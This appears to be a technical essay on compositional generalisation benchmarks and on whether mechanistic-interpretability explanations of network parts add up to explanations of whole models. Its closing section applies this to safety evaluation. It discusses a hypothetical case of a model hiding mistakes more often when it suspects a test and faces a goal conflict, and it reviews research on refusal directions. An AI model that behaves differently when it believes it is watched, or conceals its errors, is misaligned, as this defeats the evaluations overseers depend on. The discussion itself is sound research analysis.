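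The test has 21 types of new combination. Eighteen are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where the network hasn't seen it before. The other three are structural. In one, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects in training but modify subjects in the test. The other two nest clauses or phrases more deeply, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". Training sentences have at most two levels of nesting, and test sentences have three to twelve. Accuracy on all three structural types was zero or close to it.

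Lexical and structural tests concern different parts of Montague's condition. To pass a lexical test, a network must give the tested word a meaning that its existing operations can use. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical part of COGS as learning to fill fixed templates. A network could do this with a separate template for each sentence pattern. The deeper nesting in structural tests requires operations that accept their own results as input, which is how a finite grammar covers infinitely many sentences.

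An overall score can hide this difference. Each type contributes 1,000 sentences, so a network that solved all the lexical types and none of the structural ones would score 86%.

Failures on COGS are also partly due to the notation COGS uses for meanings. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that changing incidental details of the formulas, without changing what they mean, made the same networks much better at the structural types. One of the changes weakened the link between a word's grammatical position and the number in its variable. SCAN scores can instead overstate a network's ability, since *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) showed that doing well on SCAN need not require strong generalisation.

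### Learning from many small languages

Lake and Baroni had suggested in 2018 that a network might discover general rules if it trained on many tasks with similar rules. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, turned the idea into a method called meta-learning for compositionality. It uses a standard transformer and repeats these steps:

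1. A program generates a random grammar for a small artificial language.
2. The network receives several instructions in that language with their correct outputs, followed by a new instruction without one.
3. The network produces an output for the new instruction, and the training program adjusts the weights to bring it closer to the target.
4. The program moves on to another grammar, in which the words have other meanings.

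Remembering what a word meant in an earlier language doesn't help, so the network has to learn to work out meanings from examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network is given a new language.

Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people, who studied 14 instructions and then answered 10 new ones with sequences of coloured circles. People gave the answer that the grammar requires 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time when it sampled its answers according to their probabilities. For outputs longer than any in the examples, people were correct 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%. The match is close partly because the network's training targets included typical human mistakes at about the human rate. When the best network gave only its most probable answers, all of them were correct, which is better evidence that a transformer can learn to be systematic.

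The comparison with people doesn't show that the network and people use the same mechanism. Lake and Baroni also tested a symbolic program that knows the grammar and makes the same kinds of mistakes. It predicted people's answers on this task as well as the network did (log-likelihoods of −357.2 and −358.1). The network did better in a second experiment, where people guessed the meanings of unknown instructions without any examples.

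For SCAN and COGS, the researchers created the variety by swapping the meanings of words of the same type, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one episode. Error rates on the lexical tests fell below 1%, including on the test with "jump" that the networks of 2018 had failed. From these swaps, the network can learn that "jump" and "walk" are used in the same way, which the original training data hardly showed. But the swaps provide no experience with longer or deeper structures, and the method got every item wrong on SCAN's longer commands and on the three structural types in COGS.

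Large language models may acquire a similar ability without special training. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that such models can generalise compositionally from examples in the prompt. One proposed reason is that predicting the next word in a huge variety of texts amounts to meta-learning, since a text often combines ideas in ways the model has to work out as it reads.

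### Scores in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, several methods had nearly perfect scores on SCAN and COGS, so the early failures no longer show what neural networks can do. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many of these methods need extra training data or drastic changes to the architecture. A system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) scored 99.6% on SCAN and did nearly as well on every division of the data, including the one with longer commands. It trained on random grammars and used a library of patterns for SCAN during the test.

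In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) tested ordinary language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters after further training on each benchmark.

| Test | Best score in the original paper | Fu and Liu's models |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 20.8% | 12–23% |
| COGS, all 21 types | 35% | 81–84% |
| CFQ, hardest divisions | 19% | 79–84% |

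The COGS scores are still below the 86% that a model could get by answering only the lexical items correctly, so they don't show that the models can handle new structures. The low score on longer commands also doesn't show that current models in general would fail, since these two models are small and date from 2024.

The largest models are also hard to test on new combinations because, as Vegner and colleagues point out, nobody outside the companies that train them can check which combinations they have already seen. SCAN has been publicly available for years, so a model that answers correctly could have memorized the answer.

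Fu and Liu compared training a model to imitate the correct output word by word with reinforcement learning, which lets the model produce complete answers and rewards the good ones. Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on longer SCAN commands from 12% to as much as 23%, mostly on commands only slightly longer than those in training. But when the models could answer many times and needed only one correct answer, the two kinds of training did about equally well. Imitation had often made the model prefer familiar patterns, so it ranked the correct answer below a wrong one. A model can therefore answer wrongly even when it is able to produce the correct answer.

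### Compositional representations that fail to generalise

Well-organised representations can also fail to produce the right answers. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) analyses models whose inputs are combinations of parts, such as a colour and a shape. Representations count as compositionally structured if the similarity between two of them depends only on how many parts their inputs share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as it is to a red square. The main theorem is about kernel models, which keep the representations fixed and learn only how to weight them in a final sum.

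Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that such a model can only add up values for the parts and for combinations of parts that occurred in training. They call this conjunction-wise additivity. For inputs with two parts, the model's output in training is

f(a, b) = f1(a) + f2(b) + f12(a, b).

The last term lets the model fit any training data, because it can store a separate correction for each pair in that data. A new pair has no stored correction, so only f1(a) + f2(b) remains.

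Suppose that six items belong to two hidden groups, {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and that the model has to say whether two items belong together. Training shows that A goes with B, B with C, D with E, and E with F, but B does not go with E. A person could conclude that (A, C) and (D, F) belong together and that (A, F) and (D, C) do not. The model needs a score above some threshold t for the first two pairs and below t for the other two. But

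f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f1(A) + f2(C) + f1(D) + f2(F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C).

The left side would have to be more than 2t and the right side less than 2t. This is impossible, so no amount of training on the original pairs would help.

This model meets Montague's condition on the new pairs. If an item's meaning consists of its two values, f1 and f2, the operation G adds the appropriate ones. The model still fails on them because the task needs a different G. So a low score on a measure such as An and Du's homomorphism error would not guarantee correct answers to new combinations.

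Even when addition is the right operation, the model can get the amounts wrong. Suppose it has to add two numbers between −4 and 4, and its training includes only sums in which at least one number is 0. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that its answers to new sums are the correct ones multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here p counts the numbers that appear in training with every other number. Only 0 does, so p = 1. S measures how strongly the representation encodes each number separately. At S = 0.5 it encodes only the separate numbers, and m is 1. At S = 0.4 it also partly encodes the pair, and m is 2/3, so the model's answer to 3 + 3 is 4. Training tied part of the result of 3 + 0 to the pair "3 and 0", and that part is missing from the new sum. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. With p = 4 and the same S, the answer would be about 5.3.

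Image-recognition networks trained in the usual way, which can change their representations, made similar errors. Networks that had to add two handwritten digits gave compressed answers to new sums. The compression was stronger when the digits were close together, and the networks also encoded them more as a pair in that case. In another task, one part of the input indicated which of two features mattered. When the researchers left enough combinations out of training, that part alone predicted two-thirds of the training answers in the theoretical version of the task. The networks relied on this shortcut and did worse than chance on the combinations left out. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language models, and they expect that other ways of learning could avoid the limits of kernel models.

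### A proof about unlimited depth

No benchmark can test every depth of nesting. In *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (July 2026), Wei instead uses complexity theory to ask whether a transformer could learn rules that work at all depths. Wei starts from Montague's equation and treats F and G as the syntactic and semantic halves of each rule. A system has structural generalisation if it computes the correct meaning of every expression that the rules can build.

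An ordinary program with hand-written rules meets this definition, so Wei asks whether a network can learn the rules from a finite number of examples. The argument that a transformer cannot has three steps:

1. **A hard fragment of English.** Wei takes the sentences built from "true", "false", "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that". An example is "either both true and it is not the case that false or false", which is true. Finding the truth value of such sentences is at least as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, which circuits can solve if their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length.
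2. **One pass through the network.** A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Without intermediate steps, it can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class for circuits that have a fixed number of layers but contain gates that can count.
3. **Writing out intermediate steps.** With suitable weights, a transformer that writes down its reasoning can in principle compute anything a computer can. But Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, proved that what it can learn in a way that carries over to longer inputs still lies within TC⁰.

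If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as complexity theorists generally assume, it follows that a transformer can't learn to evaluate all these sentences.

Wei uses the result to interpret scores on SLOG, an extension of COGS with more structural tests. Transformers scored 40.6%, while a hybrid parser scored 70.8%. In the hybrid, a network predicts how the words combine and a hand-designed algebra computes the meaning. Wei argues that the hybrid scores higher because its designers supplied G, which is the harder half, and that one can't tell from the scores which rules a system learned and which it was given.

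The second point is sound, but the theorem doesn't explain the gap. It guarantees only that failures occur somewhere among infinitely many lengths, and Kraus and colleagues show only that some relation between training length and test length leads to failures. SLOG stops at a depth of 12, and Wei accepts that a function in TC⁰ can match any finite set of answers, so a transformer that fails at depth 3 must be failing for another reason.

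The theorem also depends on the language. If "both … and" were the only connective, a sentence would be true exactly when it didn't contain the word "false", and no amount of nesting would make it hard. Wei's definition assumes a finite set of meanings, such as true and false, whereas COGS has unlimited possible formulas. Wei leaves open which types of sentence in COGS and SLOG are hard in the relevant sense.

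Kraus and colleagues also assume an idealised training procedure that favours simple solutions and always finds a transformer that fits the training data perfectly. Real training is less reliable. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the framework behind this result the most predictive account of when transformers handle longer inputs. It also notes that, in general, no program can calculate how long the training examples need to be.

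The limit holds only for a fixed vocabulary. Kraus and colleagues prove that a transformer can learn to simulate any computer program if it has a supply of unique markers that grows with the input. Each marker labels a position, so the network can refer back to it without confusing it with similar positions. In their experiments, small transformers trained on logical formulas up to length 30 did better on formulas up to twice as long when they had markers. Wei excludes this solution because the vocabulary would no longer be finite. However, the markers add no words or rules to the language, and a real model with a limited input length needs only a limited number of them. The theorem also doesn't cover networks that repeat computations on their activations without writing out each step, and whether these networks can learn the rules is an open question.

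### Using scores to test an explanation

The network that learned from 4% of SCAN's commands got about 93% of the rest right. It can't have stored those answers, so the result rules out the explanation that it only retrieves whole commands from memory. The score is therefore some evidence that the network learned the rule, though Wei concludes that no score, however high, can be, because some lookup table would give the same answers. But the network may instead have combined memorised fragments, since nearly all the fragments in the test commands also occurred in training.

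Individual answers are often more useful than the overall score. The network that failed on "jump right and turn left" scored well overall, but that one error refutes the explanation that it always joins the actions of the two parts. A researcher who wants to keep the rule has to explain what interfered with it. The experiments with repeated answers suggest that a preference for familiar outputs may have competed with the rule, which researchers could test by intervening on the network's activations.

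An explanation can also predict errors. Lippl and Stachenfeld predicted, from the way a representation encodes pairs, that networks would underestimate new sums and that moving the digits closer together would make the errors larger. Both predictions were correct for the handwritten digits. A network that had learned to add without exception would also have handled new sums, but without these errors. New combinations are therefore most informative when rival explanations predict different answers.

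## Whether explanations of parts add up to an explanation of the whole

A wrong prediction can refute an explanation of a whole network, but it rarely shows which part of the explanation is mistaken. Researchers therefore also test the parts separately. They look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out one task, and then remove it, run it alone or merge it with another. If the explanations are compositional over components, knowing what two circuits do and how they connect should be enough to predict what they do together.

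### Circuits that can be removed or reused

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) examines whether networks solve a two-part task with two separable subnetworks. In one task, an image-recognition network saw four pictures, each showing two shapes, and had to find the odd one out. In three of the pictures, one shape was inside the other and touching it. A network could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or compare each picture with a single stored template.

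For each condition, the researchers searched for a small set of weights that could check it while ignoring the other, then removed those weights from the full network. If the network checks the two conditions separately, removing the weights for "inside" should damage its judgements about "inside" and largely spare those about "touching". If it uses one template, the removal should damage both equally.

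Most results favoured separate subnetworks, both in image networks and in a small language model that did a similar task with grammatical agreement, but there were exceptions. In networks that had to check number and touching, the check for touching had its own small subnetwork, while the check for number was spread more widely across the network. The pattern for number and two other patterns did not differ significantly from those in networks with random weights, so a search for modules can evidently find something module-like even in a network that has learned nothing.

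A circuit can be separable without being reusable. According to Lepori and colleagues, Róbert Csordás and others found in 2021 that subnetworks for one portion of the SCAN commands often failed on others. But Csordás's group had not looked for a subnetwork that performs one operation, such as turning "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, did look for single operations. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten ways of editing strings. Four of these join two strings or delete one of them, and the other six edit a single string:

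| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

For each operation, a program searched for the fewest neurons that could reproduce the model's output when all other neurons stayed at their average activity. Each resulting circuit closely matched the full model on its own task, scoring at least 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical predictions.

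The researchers then tested each circuit on the other circuits' tasks. The repeat circuit copied strings with 90% accuracy, which makes sense because repeating a string includes copying it. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task because most symbols stay in place in a swap. At the positions where the two tasks require different symbols, it scored 0.01 because it still copied the input.

The copy circuit was the smallest of the ten and lay largely inside the others, which suggests that the model reuses it. But overlap alone is weak evidence of reuse, because the circuits for reverse, swap and shift shared more neurons than most pairs of circuits did, yet did worse than other circuits on each other's tasks.

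Mondorf and colleagues also merged circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either one. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit can do the echo task, which turns A B C D into A B C D D, but the merged circuit got 78% of it right. The echo output is the first half of repeat's output followed by the first symbol of reverse's output. But there is no reason to expect this combination from the labels "repeat" and "reverse", and running one operation after the other would have produced D C B A D C B A. Merging swap with reverse gave 33% accuracy on shift and only 45% on reverse, compared with 96% for the reverse circuit alone. The researchers can therefore combine two circuits, but they have no operation that combines the two explanations into an explanation of the merged circuit.

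A clearer success comes from a smaller model. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studies a two-layer transformer trained on clock arithmetic with 59 numbers, in which the numbers to add could be given directly or through variables. A typical problem sets c = 1 and b = 17 and asks for b + 19. In their explanation, the attention layers look up the value of each variable, and the last layer adds the two numbers.

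The researchers ran the addition module by itself on all 3,481 pairs of numbers, and it got all but about two right (99.94%). In the full model, the module receives almost the same input whether the problem contains "17" or a variable that stands for 17. The two are synonyms in that context, and exchanging them leaves the result unchanged, as the substitution test requires. This helps explain why the model was 99.6% accurate when variables appeared in positions where they had never appeared during training, and 99.4% accurate on pairs of numbers that had been withheld in every form.

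The explanation also shows why, for much of its training, the model could not solve problems with b as the second number. The addition module already worked, but the attention layers were failing to fetch b's value. We can locate this fault because we know the parts and how they connect. The researchers had simplified the model to make this kind of analysis possible, for instance by leaving out the usual normalisation.

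### From Dallas to Austin

Large language models are not this simple, but at least one of their circuits has a similar form. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

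The researchers replaced the neurons in some of the model's layers with 30 million features. Few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, a program traces how the active features influence each other and the answer. The researchers then group related features by hand. In this case, a "Dallas" group activated a "Texas" group, which combined with a "say a capital" group to produce "Austin".

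They tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So the second step seems to be an operation that takes a state and returns its capital. It works less well for places that are not US states, whose features sometimes had to be much stronger to change the answer.

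The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route coexists with a shortcut. *ADAG* (2026) reports an intervention on the intermediate step in another model, Llama 3.1 8B. Steering a group of neurons labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" as the most probable answer, at 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" second at 22.1%. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" had a larger effect and made "Texas" the answer, at 93.4%, as if the model had stopped after the first step. Many other groups had labels about other states and hardly affected the answer.

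The intermediate step itself appears to be common. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to group the features, and applied this method to Gemma-2-2B on 100 questions of this kind. The intermediate step was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. They found it in 97 of the 100 questions. Suppressing the features for that step lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it, even for questions that Gemma had got wrong.

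The 97% concerns one expected step in one familiar type of question. Lindsey and colleagues tried their method on prompts more generally and found that it provided "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of them. Even then, it captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. On arithmetic problems, Patel and colleagues found that their automatic labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about.

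The explanation of each successful prompt is also incomplete. The features do not reproduce the original activations exactly, so Lindsey and colleagues add "error nodes" that supply the difference. These nodes can influence the answer but have no interpretation. They are parts without a meaning, like the a in Janssen's a[7], so we cannot write Montague's equation.

The method also does not explain why the model attends where it does, because it copies the attention patterns for each prompt and treats them as fixed. An explanation of this kind for Exoo and colleagues' model would have left out the variable lookup, which was the step that failed for b.

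### Parts whose effects depend on other parts

Even a feature with a clear label can have different effects in different places. *MicroLens* (2026) reports a version of the Dallas experiment in Gemma-3-4B. Replacing Texas with California at the word "Dallas", in layer 21, changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The same replacement at another place made the model name a state instead of its capital. We can't predict from the label "Texas" alone which effect the replacement will have.

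A feature's contribution also depends on the features around it. One of the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to text about law and government in Texas. The legal association matters little to the question about Dallas, but Lindsey and colleagues note that it might be important in another prompt. A label that is adequate for one circuit may therefore leave out what the same feature contributes to another.

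A harder problem arises when removing one part changes what other parts do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter language model completed factual statements, such as ones about which sport a person plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

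For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's own contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, because the removal may also disrupt later layers. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues examined, when they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, which made up for part of the loss. Some of the later non-attention layers, which normally push the score down, also pushed it down less. The researchers call the compensation by attention layers the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

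Some networks are trained with parts dropped out at random, which could teach them to keep backups, but the model in this study was not trained this way. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of various families and sizes. The repair was incomplete, varied from prompt to prompt, and sometimes overshot the original effect.

A small example shows what self-repair does to an explanation. Suppose part A normally adds a = 3 to the score of an answer, and a later part B adds whatever is missing from 3. The score is

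a + max(0, 3 − a).

In an ordinary run, A contributes 3 to the score and B contributes 0. If A is removed, B contributes 3, so the score is still 3. A researcher who records only the contributions from the ordinary run will wrongly conclude that the score without A is 0. Removing only B also changes nothing, so tests that remove one part at a time would make both parts look useless, even though removing both reduces the score to 0.

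Part of the dependence can arise without any backup. Before producing scores, the model in McGrath and colleagues' study divides its final activation by the square root of the average squared entry. If one part writes 3 into the first of two positions and another writes 4 into the second, the divisor is about 3.5 and the first position becomes 0.85. If we remove the second part, the divisor falls to about 2.1 and the first position rises to 1.41. The first part's influence grows by two-thirds even though its output hasn't changed. McGrath and colleagues hold the divisor fixed when they measure direct effects, so this rescaling does not explain the growth they observed in later layers.

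Layers also counteract each other when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what neighbouring layers add to the activation at each word, using cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites). If each layer built on the last, the values should be around zero or above. In five of the seven model families studied, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and some pairs were as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

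The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger later. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes those that do not fit the context. In Llama 3.1 8B, corrections were most frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text. Whatever the reason, a feature that researchers find in one layer's output may be gone one layer later. "This layer represents Texas" could therefore describe the layer correctly but mislead readers about what the rest of the network receives.

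### How small errors grow

The explanations so far have failed because they left something out or used a label that was too simple. An explanation of the whole can also fail when the explanation of every part is nearly correct, because errors from each step carry over to the next.

Suppose a network computes its answer in L steps, and we have an approximate explanation of each. When the explanation of a step receives the right input, its output is wrong by at most ε. The explanation's steps may also magnify differences: if two inputs are a distance d apart, the outputs are at most K × d apart. Let e_n be the distance between the network's state and the explanation's after n steps. The explanation of step n starts from an input that is already off by e_(n−1), so

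e_n ≤ K · e_(n−1) + ε.

The error starts at 0. After one step it is at most ε, after two steps ε(1 + K), and after three steps ε(1 + K + K²). Adding up the series for L steps gives

e_L ≤ ε(K^L − 1) / (K − 1),

or L × ε if K is exactly 1. The table shows the limit for ε = 0.01.

| Steps | K = 0.9 | K = 1 | K = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.20 | 66.5 |

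When K is below 1, earlier errors shrink and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − K), which is 0.1 for K = 0.9. When K is above 1, the total grows exponentially. Some networks reach the formula's limit exactly, such as one where every step multiplies a number by K and the step's explanation does the same but adds ε.

Gauderis and colleagues' condition of compositional faithfulness requires the reconstruction of each component to be within ε of the original, and they write that reconstructing the components "necessarily recovers global behaviour". That is correct if ε is 0. If ε is positive, the total error can become arbitrarily large unless K has a fixed value below 1 or both K and the number of steps are limited, and the definition requires neither. To keep the total error below 0.01 over ten steps with K = 1.5, each step would have to be accurate to about 0.00009.

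The definition can be read in a way that avoids the problem. Formally, it applies to everything in the syntax, which, according to a footnote, contains all the diagrams one can build from the boxes. These include the diagram of the whole network, so its reconstruction must also be within ε. But then the accuracy of the whole is a separate requirement and does not follow from the accuracy of the parts. Someone who understood only the parts would also have to put their reconstructions together, and the result need not be the same as the reconstruction of the whole.

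Gauderis and colleagues allow researchers to measure ε, the difference between a component and its explanation, on naturally occurring data alone. However, the explanation of the second step receives the slightly wrong output of the first explanation, which the network itself may never produce. The formula covers this case only because K limits how much the explanation's steps magnify differences. A limit on the network's own steps would not be enough.

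The error in a real explanation may be much smaller than the worst case. With K = 1, ten independent errors of 0.01 in random directions typically add up to about 0.03 instead of 0.1. Corrections between neighbouring layers could also reduce the error. Patrawala and colleagues found directions in which one layer cancels the previous layer's contribution almost completely, and an error along those directions should largely vanish with it. But if a model picks the highest-scoring word and two words have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can change its answer, so no finite K covers the step of choosing the word.

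### Proofs built from explanations

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much an explanation of a model's parts guarantees about the whole model. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

The explanation has two steps. The model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so the largest receives most of the attention. It then copies whatever it attends to. The researchers used this explanation to prove that a model gets at least a certain share of inputs right.

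Running the model on all 16.8 million inputs is also a proof, but it is very long and requires no understanding. An explanation shortens the proof by allowing many inputs to be treated together. The proof has to assume the worst case for any part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover. The table gives averages for four of the 102 types of proof that the researchers tried, with the number of calculations rounded to a power of two.

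| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Split the model into three pathways and check each exhaustively | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how the pathways work | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also use cheaper estimates of the leftover errors | 2^21 | 28.3% |

Splitting the model into pathways made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. This is strong evidence that the pathways are sensible parts. The fuller explanation made the proof another 16 times shorter but lowered the guarantee by a quarter, to 70.2%. It does not rule out mistakes on the other inputs, but this does not mean that it is wrong about them. When the explanation fitted a model's attention more closely, proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees.

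Gross and colleagues identify a major obstacle, which they call compounding structureless noise. The model's attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. The largest component of the product is about 620 times as large as the next, so a description that keeps only this component is very accurate. The researchers also simplified each table separately, which left a small remainder each time. They did not know how the remainders would interact, so they had to assume the worst case. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless.

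They could have avoided this by multiplying the tables together first, but the shorter proof was meant to skip that calculation. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, someone could understand each part of a network well and still have to examine the whole to find out that the small errors cancel.

Later researchers have used proofs of this kind to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, such as the symmetries of a solid. It argues that earlier explanations of these networks did not fully account for their behaviour, and its own explanation led to shorter proofs and better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, however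 researchers arrived at it. Researchers have demonstrated the method on small models with exact tasks. Applying it to a language model would also require a precise statement of what counts as a right answer.

### Wrong parts and failures of composition

Explanations are not compositional if two wholes need different explanations even though their parts have the same explanations and are connected in the same way. By this standard, self-repair is not a counterexample. In the small example, "B contributes nothing" describes B in only one run, whereas "B adds whatever is missing from 3" describes it in every run and, together with the explanation of A, gives the right score whether or not A is present. Semanticists make the same change for "the Queen of Holland" when they replace a single value with a function.

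The rescaling of activations calls for a different correction, which is to change G. The network adds the contributions of the parts and then divides by their overall size, so a G that only adds them is wrong. When a layer removes much of the previous layer's output, the mistake is probably the choice of parts, because a single layer's output is then a poor unit. Patrawala and colleagues argue that this favours methods whose features span several layers.

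The swap of Texas for California is less clear-cut. Later parts of the network may use the activation at "Dallas" differently from the activation elsewhere. In that case the connections differ, Montague's condition allows a different G for each, and the explanation only has to mention them. If the connections were the same, the explanation would have to split the label "Texas" into two, just as the "leap" language could be made compositional by giving "leap" a different meaning from "jump".

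Redescription can save any explanation, so a new label should also predict something else. "B adds whatever is missing from 3" predicts that halving A's contribution will make B add 1.5. Patrawala and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on real layers. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, which supports describing the correction as a function of the earlier layer's output.

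Error nodes leave an explanation incomplete, but this counts as a failure of composition only if researchers claim that the labelled features are sufficient to determine the model's answer. That claim would be false if two prompts had the same labelled features and connections but different answers because of their error nodes.

Compounding errors are the most serious case, because they can occur even when the parts are well chosen and every description is accurate to within ε. Two components that differ by less than ε may share a description, and later steps can magnify the difference until the wholes behave differently. A smaller ε helps if K is modest. Otherwise the explanation also has to cover how the errors of different parts interact, and the only way Gross and colleagues found to learn this in their model was to multiply the parts together.

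## What this means for explaining safety-relevant behaviour

Before releasing a language model, developers test whether it deceives people, helps with dangerous requests or misuses the software it controls. They can test only a small share of the situations the model will encounter. If 20 circumstances can each be present or absent, such as access to email or a threat to replace the model, there are more than a million (2^20) combinations. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes an essay in which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. Pachocki worries that models increasingly work in environments unlike those they were trained in, where they may not apply the values they learned.

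Developers would therefore like explanations of a model's parts that predict its behaviour in combinations of circumstances nobody has tested. If each of 20 circumstances had its own effect and only pairs interacted, just 211 numbers (a baseline, 20 single effects and 190 pair effects) would be enough to predict the model's behaviour in every combination. But models may not be so simple, and testing two circumstances at a time would miss a reaction that needs three.

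### Two circumstances that make each other worse

To illustrate such a prediction, suppose developers run a model 1,000 times under each of four conditions and count how often it misbehaves, for instance by hiding a mistake. The conditions vary in whether the model suspects it is being tested and whether there is a goal conflict, meaning that honest behaviour would prevent the model from reaching the goal it was given.

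| | No goal conflict | Goal conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No suspicion of a test | 2% | 10% |
| Suspicion of a test | 4% | 40% |

Suspicion alone raises the rate from 2% to 4%, and the goal conflict alone raises it from 2% to 10%. Adding these increases to the 2% baseline predicts 2 + 2 + 8 = 12% when both are present. Suspicion doubles the rate and the conflict multiplies it by 5, so multiplying the effects predicts 2 × 2 × 5 = 20%. Adding the effects on the logarithm of the odds, as statisticians often do, predicts about 18%. The actual rate is 40%, and with 1,000 runs chance would explain a gap of only about 3 points.

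These misses refute three particular operations, but Montague's condition requires only that some operation G exists. An operation that returns 40% for this pair would satisfy it, but would be no better than one of Zadrozny's tables. A formula with a baseline, two effects and one interaction has four adjustable numbers, so it can fit any four results. The table above can therefore neither refute nor support compositionality.

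An account of the mechanism can also explain why suspicion of a test matters little on its own and a lot during a goal conflict. Suppose researchers find that a goal conflict activates features for a dishonest shortcut, that features for harm to other people normally suppress the shortcut, and that suspicion turns the harm features off. Suspicion on its own would then have little effect because there would be hardly any shortcut to suppress. The account also makes a new prediction, that setting the harm features in runs with both circumstances to their values from runs with the goal conflict alone would lower the rate from 40% to 10%. If the rate fell only to 25%, suspicion would have to act by some other route as well.

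A counterexample would need two wholes that differ even though their parts have the same meanings and the same arrangement, as with "jump" and "leap". Suppose researchers have labelled two features "suspects a test". One responds to implausible details in the prompt, and the other to signs that the developers are watching. In the explanation, both connect to the rest of the network in the same way. Yet during a goal conflict, the safety-relevant behaviour occurs 40% of the time with the first feature and 5% of the time with the second.

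The researchers could repair the explanation by giving the two features separate labels, "nothing here is real" and "someone is watching". The new labels would need independent support, such as a correct prediction that a promise of privacy weakens the second feature's effect but not the first's. Without the repair, anyone who relied on the old label would be badly wrong about one kind of suspicion or the other. A single average over both kinds could hide this error because it would describe neither.

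### Whether refusal has independent parts

Refusal of harmful requests is the safety-relevant behaviour whose internal parts researchers have examined most directly. Arditi et al. (2024) suggested that a single direction in a model's activations determines whether the model refuses. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner et al. (2025) searched for further directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They found sets of up to five orthogonal directions in every model they tested, and mixtures of the directions in a set also affected refusal.

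Within a layer, directions at right angles look like separate parts, because changing an activation along one leaves its coordinate along the other unchanged. But the next layer can make one coordinate depend on the other. Suppose an activation is (1, 2) and the next layer adds half of the second coordinate to the first, which gives (2, 2). If an experimenter sets the second coordinate to 0 beforehand, the next layer gives (1, 0), so its first coordinate is halved even though the experimenter changed only the second.

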